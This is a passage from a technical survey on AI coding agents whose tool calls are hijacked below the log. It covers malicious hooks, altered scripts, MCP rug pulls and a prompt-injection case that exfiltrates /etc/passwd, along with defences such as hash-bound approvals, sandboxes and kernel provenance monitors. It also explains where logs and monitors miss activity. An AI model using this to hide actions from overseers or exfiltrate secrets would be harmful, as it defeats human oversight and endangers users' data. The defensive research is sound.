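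The later log still records only a request, however. If a hook leaves `pytest` unchanged and starts its own command, the final arguments are exactly what the model wrote. The same is true if the attacker has changed a script that the call runs, or the code of an MCP tool. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a script that uploads login keys. The log would still hold a single command, however late the harness wrote it. Logging closer to the tool narrows the gap but doesn't cover what happens inside the tool.

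Asking the model what happened cannot reveal the substitution either. The model can explain why it chose `pytest` and describe the report it received, but it saw only its own call and the returned result, which are already in the log. Its answers therefore have the same distribution in clean and hijacked runs. The model could run more commands to investigate, but those would go through the same harness, which could replace them too.

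In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the log. A record of all traffic between the harness and the model therefore contained the false result, and it misled another model asked to examine the run. A separate record of processes, kept outside that traffic, held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. That record revealed the substitution in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and it raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

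A model's confidence in its reading of a log is also a poor guide to how well supported that reading is. In the main experiment by Dai and colleagues, three models cited passages from logs and labelled the support for each. They overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how often something beyond the agent's own words backed up their citations.

### What audits of declared calls still catch

These audits remain useful for calls that are harmful as declared. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call before it runs. It looks, for example, for commands that would mistakenly delete a home directory or print secrets the task does not require. It also looks for dangerous commands disguised by shell encoding and for series of harmless-looking steps that together send data out. All of these can cause serious damage even if no one has tampered with the harness. The paper excludes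 attackers who already control the agent's runtime, where many execution-layer hijacks take place.

An audit can also catch a call that is harmless in itself but does not fit the task. In a test case from *HARDE* (2026), a user asks an agent to upload new files to GitHub. Instructions planted in a repository file lead the agent to propose inviting a collaborator whom the user never mentioned. A monitor reads the whole trajectory, traces the invitation to the planted text and blocks it, and the agent then finishes the upload. This single illustrative case does not give a detection rate, but it shows why the full trajectory helps, since a rule that looked only at the invitation might have allowed it. The monitor could catch the bad call because it was in the trajectory. A detector's score on such cases does not measure its recall on runs where the bad action is missing from the log.

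Other systems look at relationships between calls. VIGIL, described in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), checks the order of calls and how values pass from one to another. Fixed rules can also work well. *Before the Tool Call* gives spending limits as an example of a rule that software can enforce on each call. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a strict policy applied before each call cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% in tests of the Open Agent Passport. The review adds that this assumes the enforcing software is not compromised.

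A bad call in the log is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Zhao shows that a single recorded violation can disprove a claim about an agent, but proving the claim requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. Zhao's proof assumes that every action in the log happened. That assumption fails if an attacker replaces an action instead of adding one, so even an alarming call in the log may not have run as written. An investigator should confirm what the computer did before concluding that the logged call did any damage.

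### An older problem: time of check and time of use

Computer security researchers have studied *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* flaws since the 1970s, and the term has more recently been applied to agents. In a typical case, a program checks whether a user may open a file, but someone swaps in a different file before the program opens it.

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) studied the gap between inspection and execution in security tools that inspect system calls before the operating system carries them out. The paper distinguishes two flaws. In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, the attacker exploits the gap to break an access rule. In a *time-of-audit-to-time-of-use* flaw, the audit trail differs from what the program actually accessed, so the attacker can hide activity from anyone who reads the trail. Watson knew of no earlier research on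 the audit flaw, which is the closer precedent for execution-layer hijacking, where the computer does something other than what the log records.

Watson's attackers had to change a value during a very short interval. A malicious hook or altered script is already in place when the call arrives, so the agent version of the attack doesn't need that timing and is easier to carry out reliably.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presented the first study of time-of-check problems in language-model agents. These problems arise in the gap between successive tool calls, as when an agent reads a calendar and later books a meeting on the assumption that nothing has changed. Lilienthal and Hong judged that 56 of 66 realistic tasks contained such a gap. They also built a detector that used GPT-4o to identify risky pairs of tools from the tools' descriptions. It found only 25% of the vulnerable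 sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The detector looked for openings that an attacker could use, not for attacks, so these results don't test the argument about logs, but they do suggest that tool descriptions are a poor guide to which calls are at risk. Combining two calls into one operation cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in one test environment.

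Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found the same kind of flaw across ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. In their example, an agent decides to click a button, an advertisement then loads over it, and the click lands on the advertisement. They write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the target that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The flaw occurs when the page changes from *s* to *s′* before the agent acts, and

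Bind(*a*, *s*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s′*).

The agent issues the same action, but it reaches a different target. This can also happen when the shell looks up a program by name. The log records the command `pytest` (*a*), but not which program the shell finds under that name at that moment, Bind(*a*, *s*).

Jiang and colleagues reduce the risk by checking the page again immediately before the action and cancelling the action if a relevant part has changed. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Operating systems offer a stronger remedy by binding a reference to a particular file early and reusing it from then on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes ZTAC, an agent system that follows a similar principle. ZTAC identifies the exact object before granting permission, then checks at the time of use that the operation reaches that object.

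Verifying `pytest` would mean specifying the exact program file in advance and confirming that the same file runs. This would catch an attacker who put a different program under the same name, but not a hook that lets the real `pytest` run and starts a second command beside it, because the `pytest` file has not changed.

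## What can be checked before the tool runs

An attacker who hijacks a tool call usually has to prepare something first, such as a new hook, an altered tool or a program with a familiar name. A team that looks for these preparations can stop some hijacks before they do harm. The team would probably start by comparing each tool's code with its description before installing the tool, and then control later updates. It can also tie each approval to a call's exact arguments and confine the tool while it runs.

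### Comparing a tool's code with its description

A model chooses a tool by reading its description, and the Model Context Protocol has no built-in way to verify that the description fits the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often it does not. Write F for a tool's functions and E for its effects on its surroundings, such as files changed or data sent. Their definition counts a tool as inconsistent if

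F(description) ≠ F(code), or E(code) ⊈ E(description).

The first condition covers a tool that does a different job from the one described, or whose job is broader or narrower than described. The second covers a tool that does the described job but has side effects the description leaves out. One tool in the study is described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploads them to an outside service.

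Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which reads a tool's source code without running it. It collects the tool's main function, the project's helper functions up to three calls deep, and sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then answers two opposed prompts, one on whether the tool's description and code agree and the other on whether they conflict. If the answers differ, the model weighs the two explanations in response to a third prompt.

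The wording of the question mattered a great deal. On 400 hand-labelled real tools, using the first prompt alone identified 47% of the mismatches. Using the second identified all of them, but about a fifth of the flags were wrong. The full procedure reached 96.0% precision and 97.5% recall.

That recall figure overstates what to expect in ordinary use, because half of the 400 tools were ones the checker had flagged, and it flags only about 11% of the tools it examines. Among the 200 labelled tools it passed, it missed 5 mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches in the whole study and correctly found about 1,830, a recall of roughly 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

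The sample held 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, all written in Python. No description was given for 2,170 of the tools. The checker found a mismatch in 1,907 of the remaining 17,030, or 11.2% (9.9% of the whole sample). About 35% of servers had at least one mismatched tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

Most of these mismatches have little to do with hijacking. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that promised features the code lacked. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of mismatches, or just under 3% of the tools compared. Shi and colleagues counted mismatches regardless of the developer's intent, and outdated documentation can cause them as easily as malice can. None of these figures is therefore a rate of malicious tools, though a flag from the checker is still a good reason to read the code.

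General security scanners are a poor substitute. Of the 197 real mismatches in the labelled set, Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit, another code scanner, flagged 34, though neither was designed to find such mismatches. The scanners in the HookPry tests also missed nearly half of the malicious plugins.

In the `pytest` example, the comparison would find nothing, because a shell tool is described as running commands and does so in both runs. The check helps find malicious code inside a tool if the team can read the source and the server runs that same code.

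### Pinning versions and renewing permission

Code can change after the first inspection. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP, notes that the protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or contents. Clients trust a server because of its address or location on disk. A server can therefore behave well until users approve it and then change, which security researchers call a "rug pull".

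Shen and colleagues recommend three remedies. Signing the manifest, which lists the server's tools and their descriptions, shows who published it and exposes later edits. Content-addressable packaging identifies a package by a fingerprint of its contents, so an altered package no longer matches. Mutual authentication makes the client and server prove their identities to each other.

A malicious developer can sign a malicious update, so a signature does not show that the code is safe. *Pinning* gives firmer control because the team installs one exact version, ideally identified by its fingerprint, and keeps it until someone has reviewed the next. However, security fixes also have to wait for that review. Pinning cannot help with a tool that runs on somebody else's server, because the operator can change the code there without changing anything on the user's computer.

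Hooks need a separate rule, because a pinned plugin will eventually receive an update, and the update may add a hook. A harness can stop new hooks from inheriting the plugin's earlier approval, which Li and colleagues expected would defeat HookPry. Codex CLI has such a rule. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, it stores a fingerprint of each hook definition the user trusts and skips new or changed hooks until the user has reviewed them. Installing a plugin does not approve its hooks. Users can turn off the review for a single run, and administrator-managed hooks do not need it.

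Claude Code's hook menu shows each hook's command and source, but Anthropic describes it as read-only, and the harness normally picks up edits to hooks in settings files automatically. Administrators can turn on `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, except those from plugins the organisation has forced on. If a company's developers do not need their own hooks, this is probably the simplest way to close the route that HookPry used.

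Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* found that in Codex 0.143.0, the second review of a hook covered its definition but not the contents of any file it referred to. If a user approved a hook that ran `check.py`, the approval still held after someone rewrote `check.py`. A project's MCP servers started without this second review.

Codex's rule is hard to reconcile with HookPry's 65.0% success rate on Codex CLI. The tested version may have lacked the review, the test setup may have approved the hooks, or the updates may have changed only the files that the hooks run. A team that depends on the rule should test it by updating a harmless plugin to add one hook and change the script that an existing hook runs, then checking whether each hook runs.

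In the example, if the hook arrived in an update, requiring renewed permission would stop it before it could start the second command. This would not stop a hook that was already in the plugin when the user approved the plugin, or one the user approved without understanding it.

### Tying approval to the exact arguments

Even with trusted software, an approval often covers more than the person had in mind. Das gives the example of a user who allows an agent to use tools for a session. That consent does not specify any arguments, so approval of a search can end up covering a transfer. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has a single author and reports no tests. Its procedure is as follows:

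1. The harness holds the model's call, puts the arguments into a standard form and computes a hash, a fingerprint that changes if any argument changes.
2. A protected service checks the call against the current policy. If the call passes, the service issues an authorisation tied to the hash, the tool, the destination and the component that will run the tool. The authorisation works once, and in Das's example it expires after nine seconds.
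3. Immediately before running the tool, that component hashes the arguments it is about to use. It proceeds only if

   H(arguments to run) = H(arguments approved).

An authorisation for a refund of 12.00 would therefore not cover one of 1,200.00. If a hook replaced `pytest` with another command between the first step and the third, the hashes would differ and the call would stop. But if the harness computed the first hash after its hooks had run, it would approve the attacker's version.

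Das warns that a path may still bypass the final check, or that an argument may itself be a program that the tool interprets. The `pytest` example has both problems. A hook that starts its own command bypasses the check, and any shell command is a small program whose effects depend on much more than its text. Das requires every path that could produce the same effect to either enforce the check or be blocked from producing that effect. For hooks, that would mean controlling every process the harness starts.

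OpenClaw already applies a simpler rule. Its hooks can rewrite a call's parameters until one of them requests the user's approval. The harness then freezes the parameters, and later hooks can block the call but not change it. If no hook requests approval, the last rewrite takes effect. Because a hook can rewrite the call before approval is requested, the approval prompt has to show the version that will run. OpenClaw once failed to do this in some cases, according to an entry in the vulnerability database OSV. Since version 2026.3.11, it has tied approvals to the exact arguments it executes.

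This protection is worth having because rewriting is a normal feature of these products. For example, Snowflake documents it for its Cortex Code agent, using the same field name as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

| Harness | What a hook can rewrite before the call | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tool arguments | Auto mode can deny some rewritten calls |
| Codex CLI | Shell commands, file patches and MCP arguments | The hook must also allow the call; hooks that answer approval requests cannot rewrite it |
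| OpenClaw | Parameters of its own tools | None after an approval request; no rewriting of Codex's native tools |
| Cortex Code | Tool arguments | None listed for the field |
| Copilot CLI | Tool arguments | Since April 2026 |
| Cursor | Shell commands and file paths | Ignores changes to file contents |

The comparison belongs in the harness, after the last hook. It would not work well as a hook added by the team, because Claude Code and Codex CLI run matching hooks at the same time, and OpenClaw gives each hook a copy of the original call without the other hooks' changes. The team's hook would therefore examine `pytest` and approve it while the attacker's hook returned something else. In Claude Code, a hook that crashes or times out also normally lets the call proceed, unless the operator has set `onFailure` to `block`.

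### How an approved command can start an altered script

If somebody edits `build.sh` after a user approves the command `sh build.sh` but before it runs, the arguments and their hash stay the same. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the hash fixes the action *a* but not the state *s* in which the computer carries it out.

GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) explains this flaw, which OpenClaw had until March 2026. The developers needed several attempts to fix it. The first took a snapshot of the script at approval, but only for shell scripts and a few interpreters (the programs that run scripts). A day later they found two interpreters it did not cover. Another entry in OSV lists others that were not covered until version 2026.3.11.

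OpenClaw then stopped relying on a list of known cases. When a command that needs approval runs an interpreter, OpenClaw now tries to identify the one local file that the command will execute. If it cannot find exactly one, it blocks the command. This includes package scripts, which can start a chain of other programs. OpenClaw recommends running these in a sandbox or explicitly choosing to trust them. It also blocks a command if the file changes between approval and execution. The documentation calls this protection best-effort.

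Program names had the same weakness. Vulners' *OpenClaw*, a security advisory, describes how a command approved by name could later run a different program if the search path changed. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says that approved runs on a connected machine are now also tied to the program's full path "when applicable". OpenClaw's hooks cannot change the search path for its shell commands.

These measures would stop an attacker who put a false `pytest` ahead of the real one after the approval, but they would do much less about the files that `pytest` loads. It imports every test it finds, along with the project's own code and libraries, so a snapshot of one file is not enough. The team cannot freeze all of those files, because the agent's job is to edit them. An altered test could still read the private key without any change to the command.

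### Analysing the code and confining it

If the text of a call isn't enough to determine what the computer will do, the remaining option is to limit the computer's actions. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Brown University that combines code analysis with sandboxes, which restrict the files and hosts a program can reach.

The tool's developer first runs an analyser that lists every kind of effect the code could have, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. The client, the application that connects the model to the tool, receives this list and blocks the tool if the list conflicts with the user's policy. On its own, this check is too strict. A tool that writes to whatever path the call supplies could write anywhere, so the client would have to reject it even when the path was harmless.

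For this reason, the developer also wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the real path or host at the moment of use. The client sends the sandbox's limits with each call, so a tool can have network access for one task and not for the next. The analyser then checks the code again to confirm that no operation bypasses its sandbox and that the tool cannot change the limits.

Adam and colleagues tested this on three scenarios, each with an intended and a harmful version. In one harmful version, a tool wrote a file as requested but also sent undisclosed usage data to an outside server while the developer was working on private code. They recorded sessions with Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

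| Protection | Harmful versions blocked, of 3 | Intended versions allowed, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole tool server | 1 | 2 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 | 2 |
| Analysis with fine-grained sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

Six cases chosen by the system's designers show that the mechanism can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would stop an attacker. Each prompt in the test also came with a suitable policy, and supplying one may be the hardest part in practice. The result for the single sandbox depends on its fixed rules, which allowed network access. Stricter rules would have blocked more of both the harmful versions and the legitimate work.

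The prototype analyses tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections in Python and JavaScript, where it is harder to predict what code will do. Their threat model covers careless developers and misleading descriptions, but not someone who tampers with the server's machine or the compiled program. The design also requires *remote attestation*, a hardware-backed proof to the client that the server is running the code the developer analysed. The prototype does not include this, as it consists only of the analyser, the sandbox library and a modified client.

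The analysis cannot examine what happens inside shell commands such as `pytest`, so the prototype runs them in a sandbox. It holds back their file changes until the program exits, then checks them against the policy. Network requests go through a proxy that allows only listed domains. If an altered test started the second command, that command would also run in the sandbox. It might still read the private key, unless the policy hid the file, but the proxy would stop it from contacting an unlisted host. An attacker could still send the key to a site that the project legitimately uses, because the proxy does not distinguish between pages on the same domain.

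This sandbox would not contain a hook's command, because the harness starts that command outside the tool. A sandbox around the whole harness would contain the hook too, but it would have to permit everything the harness and its tools legitimately need. Other systems, such as ActPlane, enforce limits in the operating system.

The largest gap is therefore a hook that is already approved, or one whose script changed after approval. It can leave the model's `pytest` command unchanged and start a second command that none of the four checks examines.

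| Substitution point | Compare code with description | Pin versions and renew permission | Tie approval to arguments | Analyse and sandbox the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between model and harness | Open | Open | Open, though an approver may notice the forged call | Partly closed: the policy limits what a forged call can do |
| Hook before the call | Open | Closed for hooks added by an update, if the review includes their scripts | Closed for rewritten arguments; open for added commands | Partly closed for rewritten arguments; open for added commands |
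| Registered tool | Open | Partly closed, if the harness verifies the tool's signed identity | Partly closed, if the approval also fixes the tool's source | Partly closed, with attestation |
| The tool's own code | Partly closed, if the source is available | Closed for unreviewed updates; open for code that was malicious from the start | Open | Mostly closed, with attestation and code that the analyser can handle |
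| Program found by name, or a changed script | Open | Partly closed, if the change comes in a package update | Partly closed, if the approval also fixes the program's path and the script's contents | Partly closed: the sandbox limits file changes and network access |
| Hook after the call | Open | Closed for hooks added by an update, if the review includes their scripts | Open | Open |

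## Recording what runs and linking it to the call

To catch a hook that starts a second command beside `pytest`, an operator needs a record of what the computer did. Where events are recorded determines what the record contains and which software could falsify it. The operator then has to link the recorded events to declared calls, because whether an event is suspicious can depend on the call. An agent pushing code to a server may have good reason to read a private key, but one running tests usually does not.

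### Choosing a recording point

| Recording point | What it captures in the hijacked `pytest` run | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own telemetry | The `pytest` call, its approval and its running time; with extra settings, the fact that a hook ran | The harness and everything loaded into it |
| A wrapper around the shell | The text that the shell received for `pytest` | The harness, the wrapper and the shell's settings |
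| The Linux audit system | Both commands, the opening of the key file and the outside address | The kernel and the service that writes the audit log |
| eBPF | The same events, plus the model's traffic if the monitor reads it | The kernel and the privileged program that loads the monitor |
| Network logs | The outside host, plus the data sent if a proxy can decrypt it | The proxy or network sensor |
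| A virtual machine around the agent | Nothing by itself, but a recorder inside it can capture all of the above | The kernel and recorder inside the machine, and the host that runs it |

Telemetry is the easiest record to obtain. Claude Code records each tool call as a span, with child spans for the permission decision and the execution. Hooks get their own spans only under detailed beta tracing, which is available in interactive sessions only if Anthropic has approved the organisation. A hook span would show that something ran before `pytest`, but not that it opened a private key. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a similar export for Codex that covers prompts, approvals and tool results. It is off by default.

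A gap in this telemetry is hard to interpret. If Claude Code can't reach the collection server, it drops the data and by default reports no error, according to Anthropic. Any data still in its buffer is also lost if the process dies suddenly. More seriously, the harness writes this record, so an attacker who can change the harness may also be able to change the record.

A recorder can also run in a hook. CNCF, the foundation that hosts the security tool Falco, describes one called Prempti, which checks each call against Falco rules before the tool runs. It needs no administrator rights and works on Linux, macOS and Windows. However, it records calls only as the agent declares them. If the agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti logs those two commands but nothing that the program does. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel recorder for capturing the program's actions.

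A wrapper around the shell captures the command slightly later. Bash can load a chosen file before it runs a command, and *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this feature to report the exact text that Bash received. Like any late log of the call, this text would show a rewritten `pytest` command, but it would include a hook's own command only if that command also went through a Bash shell set to load the same file.

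Yang and colleagues also found that commands often change by accident. They studied 47,828 shell calls from developers' ordinary work on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text, for example by cutting off a long argument or merging pairs of backslashes. Some differences in the text don't affect the action, and comparing commands character by character wrongly classed 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed. Yang and colleagues therefore parsed both versions with the receiving program's parser and compared the results, which gave a verdict on 99.98% of 32,259 Bash calls. A monitor that flags every difference in wording would raise many false alarms on such machines.

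The remaining software recorders collect system calls and similar events from the kernel, the core of the operating system, so they can record an action no matter which program performs it.

Linux's built-in audit system logs system calls according to a set of rules. For their analysis of agents' reliability, Bühler and colleagues limited the rules to the agent's user account and process tree. They added a plugin called laurel, which converts the entries to a structured format that includes each program's full arguments. To keep the log manageable, they left out frequent calls that do not name a file, host or program. Most of these act on a file that is already open. The log would therefore show that a program opened the private key, but not how much of the file it read.

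*strace*, a common diagnostic tool, lists the system calls a running command makes. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs it on each command the agent proposes. The tracing stops when the foreground command exits, so it does not cover background processes that keep running. A tracer attached to the `pytest` command would also miss a hook that the harness starts separately.

eBPF programs attach to events inside the kernel, such as the start of a program or a network connection. The kernel checks each eBPF program before loading it and rejects those it cannot show to be safe to run. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, list what an operator still has to trust: the kernel, its eBPF components and the privileged program that loads the monitor. The harness is not on the list, which is the main advantage over telemetry. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)*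 (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents' actions, notes that ordinary programs cannot bypass these kernel hooks without compromising the kernel or running outside the monitored environment. The semantic gap remains, however: the record contains `connect` and `open`, not "send email" or "query database".

The monitor also has to follow the right processes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which used eBPF to check whether attacks on agents had worked, warns that a monitor attached to one process ID misses everything that process starts. The researchers added filters to follow new child processes, and others for Docker commands. Docker runs programs in containers started by its own background service, so those programs do not appear below the agent in the process tree.

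Network logs add details that the kernel record lacks. Sistla and colleagues explain that network system calls show only a numerical address, so they send traffic through a local proxy that records the web address, headers and content. Bühler and colleagues used the network monitor Zeek to match numerical addresses to host names. Operators should keep both the address and the name, because malware can imitate a trusted name, as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm does. A proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic to record its content, and Sistla and colleagues did this only for the services they emulated in their tests. Network logs also do not usually identify the process that made a connection.

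Bühler and colleagues control the conditions by running the recorders inside a virtual machine, which they start fresh from the same saved image for each run. They start recording after setup and stop before collecting the results, so neither step appears as agent behaviour. This works well for testing a skill before adopting it, but it may not reproduce what happens on a developer's own computer. For instance, they ran Codex with its plugins disabled, so a malicious hook in a plugin would not have loaded.

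For the `pytest` case, the best choice is a kernel recorder that starts before the harness and covers both the harness and its tools, with a network log to supply host names. The recorder captures both commands without relying on the software the attacker changed.

### The example as a process tree

To start a program on Linux, an existing process usually copies itself, and the copy then loads the new program through `execve`. A monitor that records both steps can store the program's path and arguments, its process ID, its parent's process ID, the time, and the user.

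Suppose the harness is process 4100 and an attacker's hook runs a script called `check.sh`. The monitor might record these program starts:

| Time | Process | Parent | User | Program | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:31.140 | 4210 | 4100 | `dev` | `/usr/bin/sh` | `sh check.sh` |
| 10:02:31.152 | 4211 | 4210 | `dev` | `/usr/bin/curl` | An upload to an outside host |
| 10:02:31.900 | 4220 | 4100 | `dev` | `/usr/bin/bash` | `bash -c pytest` |
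| 10:02:31.921 | 4221 | 4220 | `dev` | `/home/dev/project/.venv/bin/python` | `python .venv/bin/pytest` |

In the clean run, only the last two programs start. The parent column is enough to build both trees:

```
Clean run
harness (4100)
└── bash -c pytest (4220)
    └── python .venv/bin/pytest (4221)

Hijacked run
harness (4100)
├── sh check.sh (4210)                  <- no declared call
│   └── curl (4211)                     <- opens the private key,
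│                                          contacts an outside host
└── bash -c pytest (4220)
    └── python .venv/bin/pytest (4221)
```

The extra shell sits directly below the harness because, as Li and colleagues note, the harness runs hooks itself. Its position helps narrow down the cause. If an altered test had launched the second command, the command would appear below Python. If the shell had found a false `pytest`, the program's path would differ. The user column does not help because the hook and the tests both run as the developer. Giving the agent its own account would separate its activity from the developer's other programs, but it would not separate the hook from the tests.

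A hook that runs inside the harness's process adds no new entry to the process tree. If the hook read the private key, the monitor would record the harness, process 4100, opening the file. The monitor therefore has to record the harness's files and connections too, even though the harness opens many files for legitimate reasons.

The tree can also become inaccurate over a long session. Linux reuses process IDs, so the monitor should identify each process by both its ID and its start time. If a parent exits before its child, Linux gives the child a new parent, often a system service. A monitor that looks up the parent later may attach the child to the wrong part of the tree, so it should record the parent when the child starts.

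Bühler and colleagues show what the audit system records when a script uploads login keys. The script starts, `curl` opens the private key `id_rsa`, and `curl` then connects to `drop.example.net`. Harmless calls can also trigger a lot of activity. In another run, the agent declared one piece of code to look up seven titles, and the audit system recorded 35 connections to the citation service Crossref.

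### Matching events to the model's output

The process tree shows that the harness started the extra shell, but not which call the harness was handling at the time. In a long session, an investigator needs to identify that call to compare the action with the request.

When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the execution span for that call. The Python process would inherit the variable, so a monitor that recorded it could connect the process to the `pytest` call without guessing. Anthropic describes the variable for Bash and PowerShell commands, so an operator should check whether hooks receive it too. If Claude Code connects through a company gateway, the operator has to turn the variable on separately. Any program can change the value before starting another program, so a matching value doesn't prove which call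 a process came from.

*AgentSight* does not need the harness to supply an identifier. It uses eBPF in two places. One set of probes reads the traffic between the harness and the model, at the point where the encryption library handles it as plain text. Another records system calls and the start of new processes. The monitor then joins the two streams using three kinds of evidence:

1. *Process ancestry.* The event comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
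2. *Time.* The event happens shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. *Matching arguments.* A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and looks for signs of an attack.

To test this on a prompt injection, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions. These led the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists a computer's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. The command was disguised as a necessary build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.

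This single case shows that the recorder can capture an attack from the first web request to the theft. The case does not test a hijacked tool, because the harmful command came from the model and could match text in its response. In the `pytest` example, the hook's command would match on ancestry and probably on time, but not on arguments. A missing match is weak evidence by itself, because the tests also open libraries and temporary files that the model never named.

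In such a record, AgentSight might place the theft beside the `pytest` response, and a reviewer might conclude that the model asked for the theft. The reviewer can avoid this mistake by reading the response itself. AgentSight captures it separately from the harness's log, so that copy would contain the original `pytest` command even if a hook had rewritten the command and the harness had logged only the new version.

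The time window can also miss events that belong to a call. If a user takes ten seconds to approve `pytest`, the command starts long after the window has closed. Later events in a slow test run fall outside it too. Ancestry still connects these events to the agent, but if the agent runs several calls at once, ancestry alone may not show which model response led to a given event.

### Actions that start hours later

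An attacker can break the link by leaving code for another program to run. For example, the second command might add a job to *cron*, the Linux scheduler. When cron runs the job an hour later, the new process is not a descendant of the agent, and the agent may have stopped by then.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by attaching labels to files, processes and network connections. Their monitor also reads the model's traffic through eBPF. It passes the labels on as follows:

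1. When the harness sends a new, independent prompt to the model, the monitor gives the sending thread a numbered label.
2. A process that the labelled process starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, the monitor associates the label with that file.
4. A process that later opens or runs the file receives the label.
5. *Sockets*, the endpoints of network connections, can pass the label from a sender to a receiver.

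The monitor keeps the labels in the kernel's memory, without changing the files.

Bao and colleagues report two cases. In the first, an attacker asks an agent to install an hourly job. The agent writes a script and a schedule entry, and cron later runs the script, which opens a shell and connects it to a network address. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model and traced the shell and connection back to the exchange that produced the script. In the second case, an agent adds an instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents, that links an ordinary request to a shell command. An agent in a later, independent session reads the file and runs the command. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

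A language model then rated both cases at threat level 5, with confidence of 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Bao and colleagues have not measured how accurate these ratings are, so the confidence figures should not be read as detection rates.

AgentSight would probably miss the link in both cases, because it follows one process tree and looks for events soon after a model response. Bao and colleagues infer this from AgentSight's design and do not report running it on either case. They also say that AgentLoupe's own rates of false and missed links "remain unquantified". Two successful demonstrations are too few to estimate those rates.

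False links are a particular concern because labels can spread quickly. If an agent writes to a configuration file that twenty programs later open, all twenty could receive the agent's label, even if none of them used the text it wrote. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and storing a reference to the old one. It also blocks an older label from replacing a newer one and records the blocked transfer.

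Both cases begin with actions that the model declared. In a hijacked run, a hook's process would presumably inherit the label of the current exchange, and so would any job it scheduled. An investigator could use the label to find the right moment in the right session. But the label would be the same whether the model or the hook had scheduled the job, so the investigator would still have to check the declared calls.

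Agent-Warden uses a simpler label that marks a process or file as connected to the agent, without identifying a particular prompt. Cui and colleagues tested it with a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. They ran the test 30 times for each combination of two types of computer and two ways of storing the labels, and the monitor rebuilt the full chain of events in all 120 runs. An ordinary application trace from Langfuse stopped at the file, because the program that read the file did not report to Langfuse.

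The 120 successes show that the method is repeatable, but they all come from one prepared sequence of actions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can create false links. When a child process ends, for example, the monitor links its state to the parent, even if the parent never used the child's output. If the parent has already exited, the link may point to a system service instead. The file labels also disappear when the computer restarts, and can be lost earlier if it runs short of memory, so an attacker's scheduled job could outlast them.

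### One tool server with many requests

An MCP server may handle requests from many agents in a single process. As Anand explains in *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, this makes it difficult to trace an event to the request that caused it. The kernel identifies events by process number, while the server identifies requests by request number. If process 12345 is handling requests 41 and 42 when it opens a password file, the kernel record does not show which request was responsible. The process tree does not help either, because both requests share a process.

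Anand proposes that at the start of each request, the server write an entry in a kernel table linking the server's process number to the request number. Any process the server then starts inherits the request number. If the server starts process 12400 while handling request 42, and that process opens `/etc/passwd`, the monitor can attribute the access to request 42.

This works best when each request starts its own process. If the table holds one entry per server process, as Anand describes it, a second request could overwrite the first one's entry while both are still running. A file the server itself opened might then be attributed to the wrong request. Recording the thread as well would work for some servers, but others switch between requests within one thread. The operator also has to trust the server to write the correct number, and a malicious server could attribute its theft to someone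 else's request.

Where attribution matters, an operator can avoid most of this by running a separate server process for each agent, or even for each request. The operator can also pass an identifier with the call. Claude Code, for example, can send its trace identifier with requests to MCP servers over the web, but the server has to record the identifier and link it to its own actions. If another company runs the server, the operator depends on that company to do both.

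### What recording costs

Recording events slows the system, and passing labels between files and processes slows it further. Published measurements suggest the slowdown is usually modest, though they come from different computers and tasks.

| Monitor | Measured slowdown | Test |
|---|---|---|
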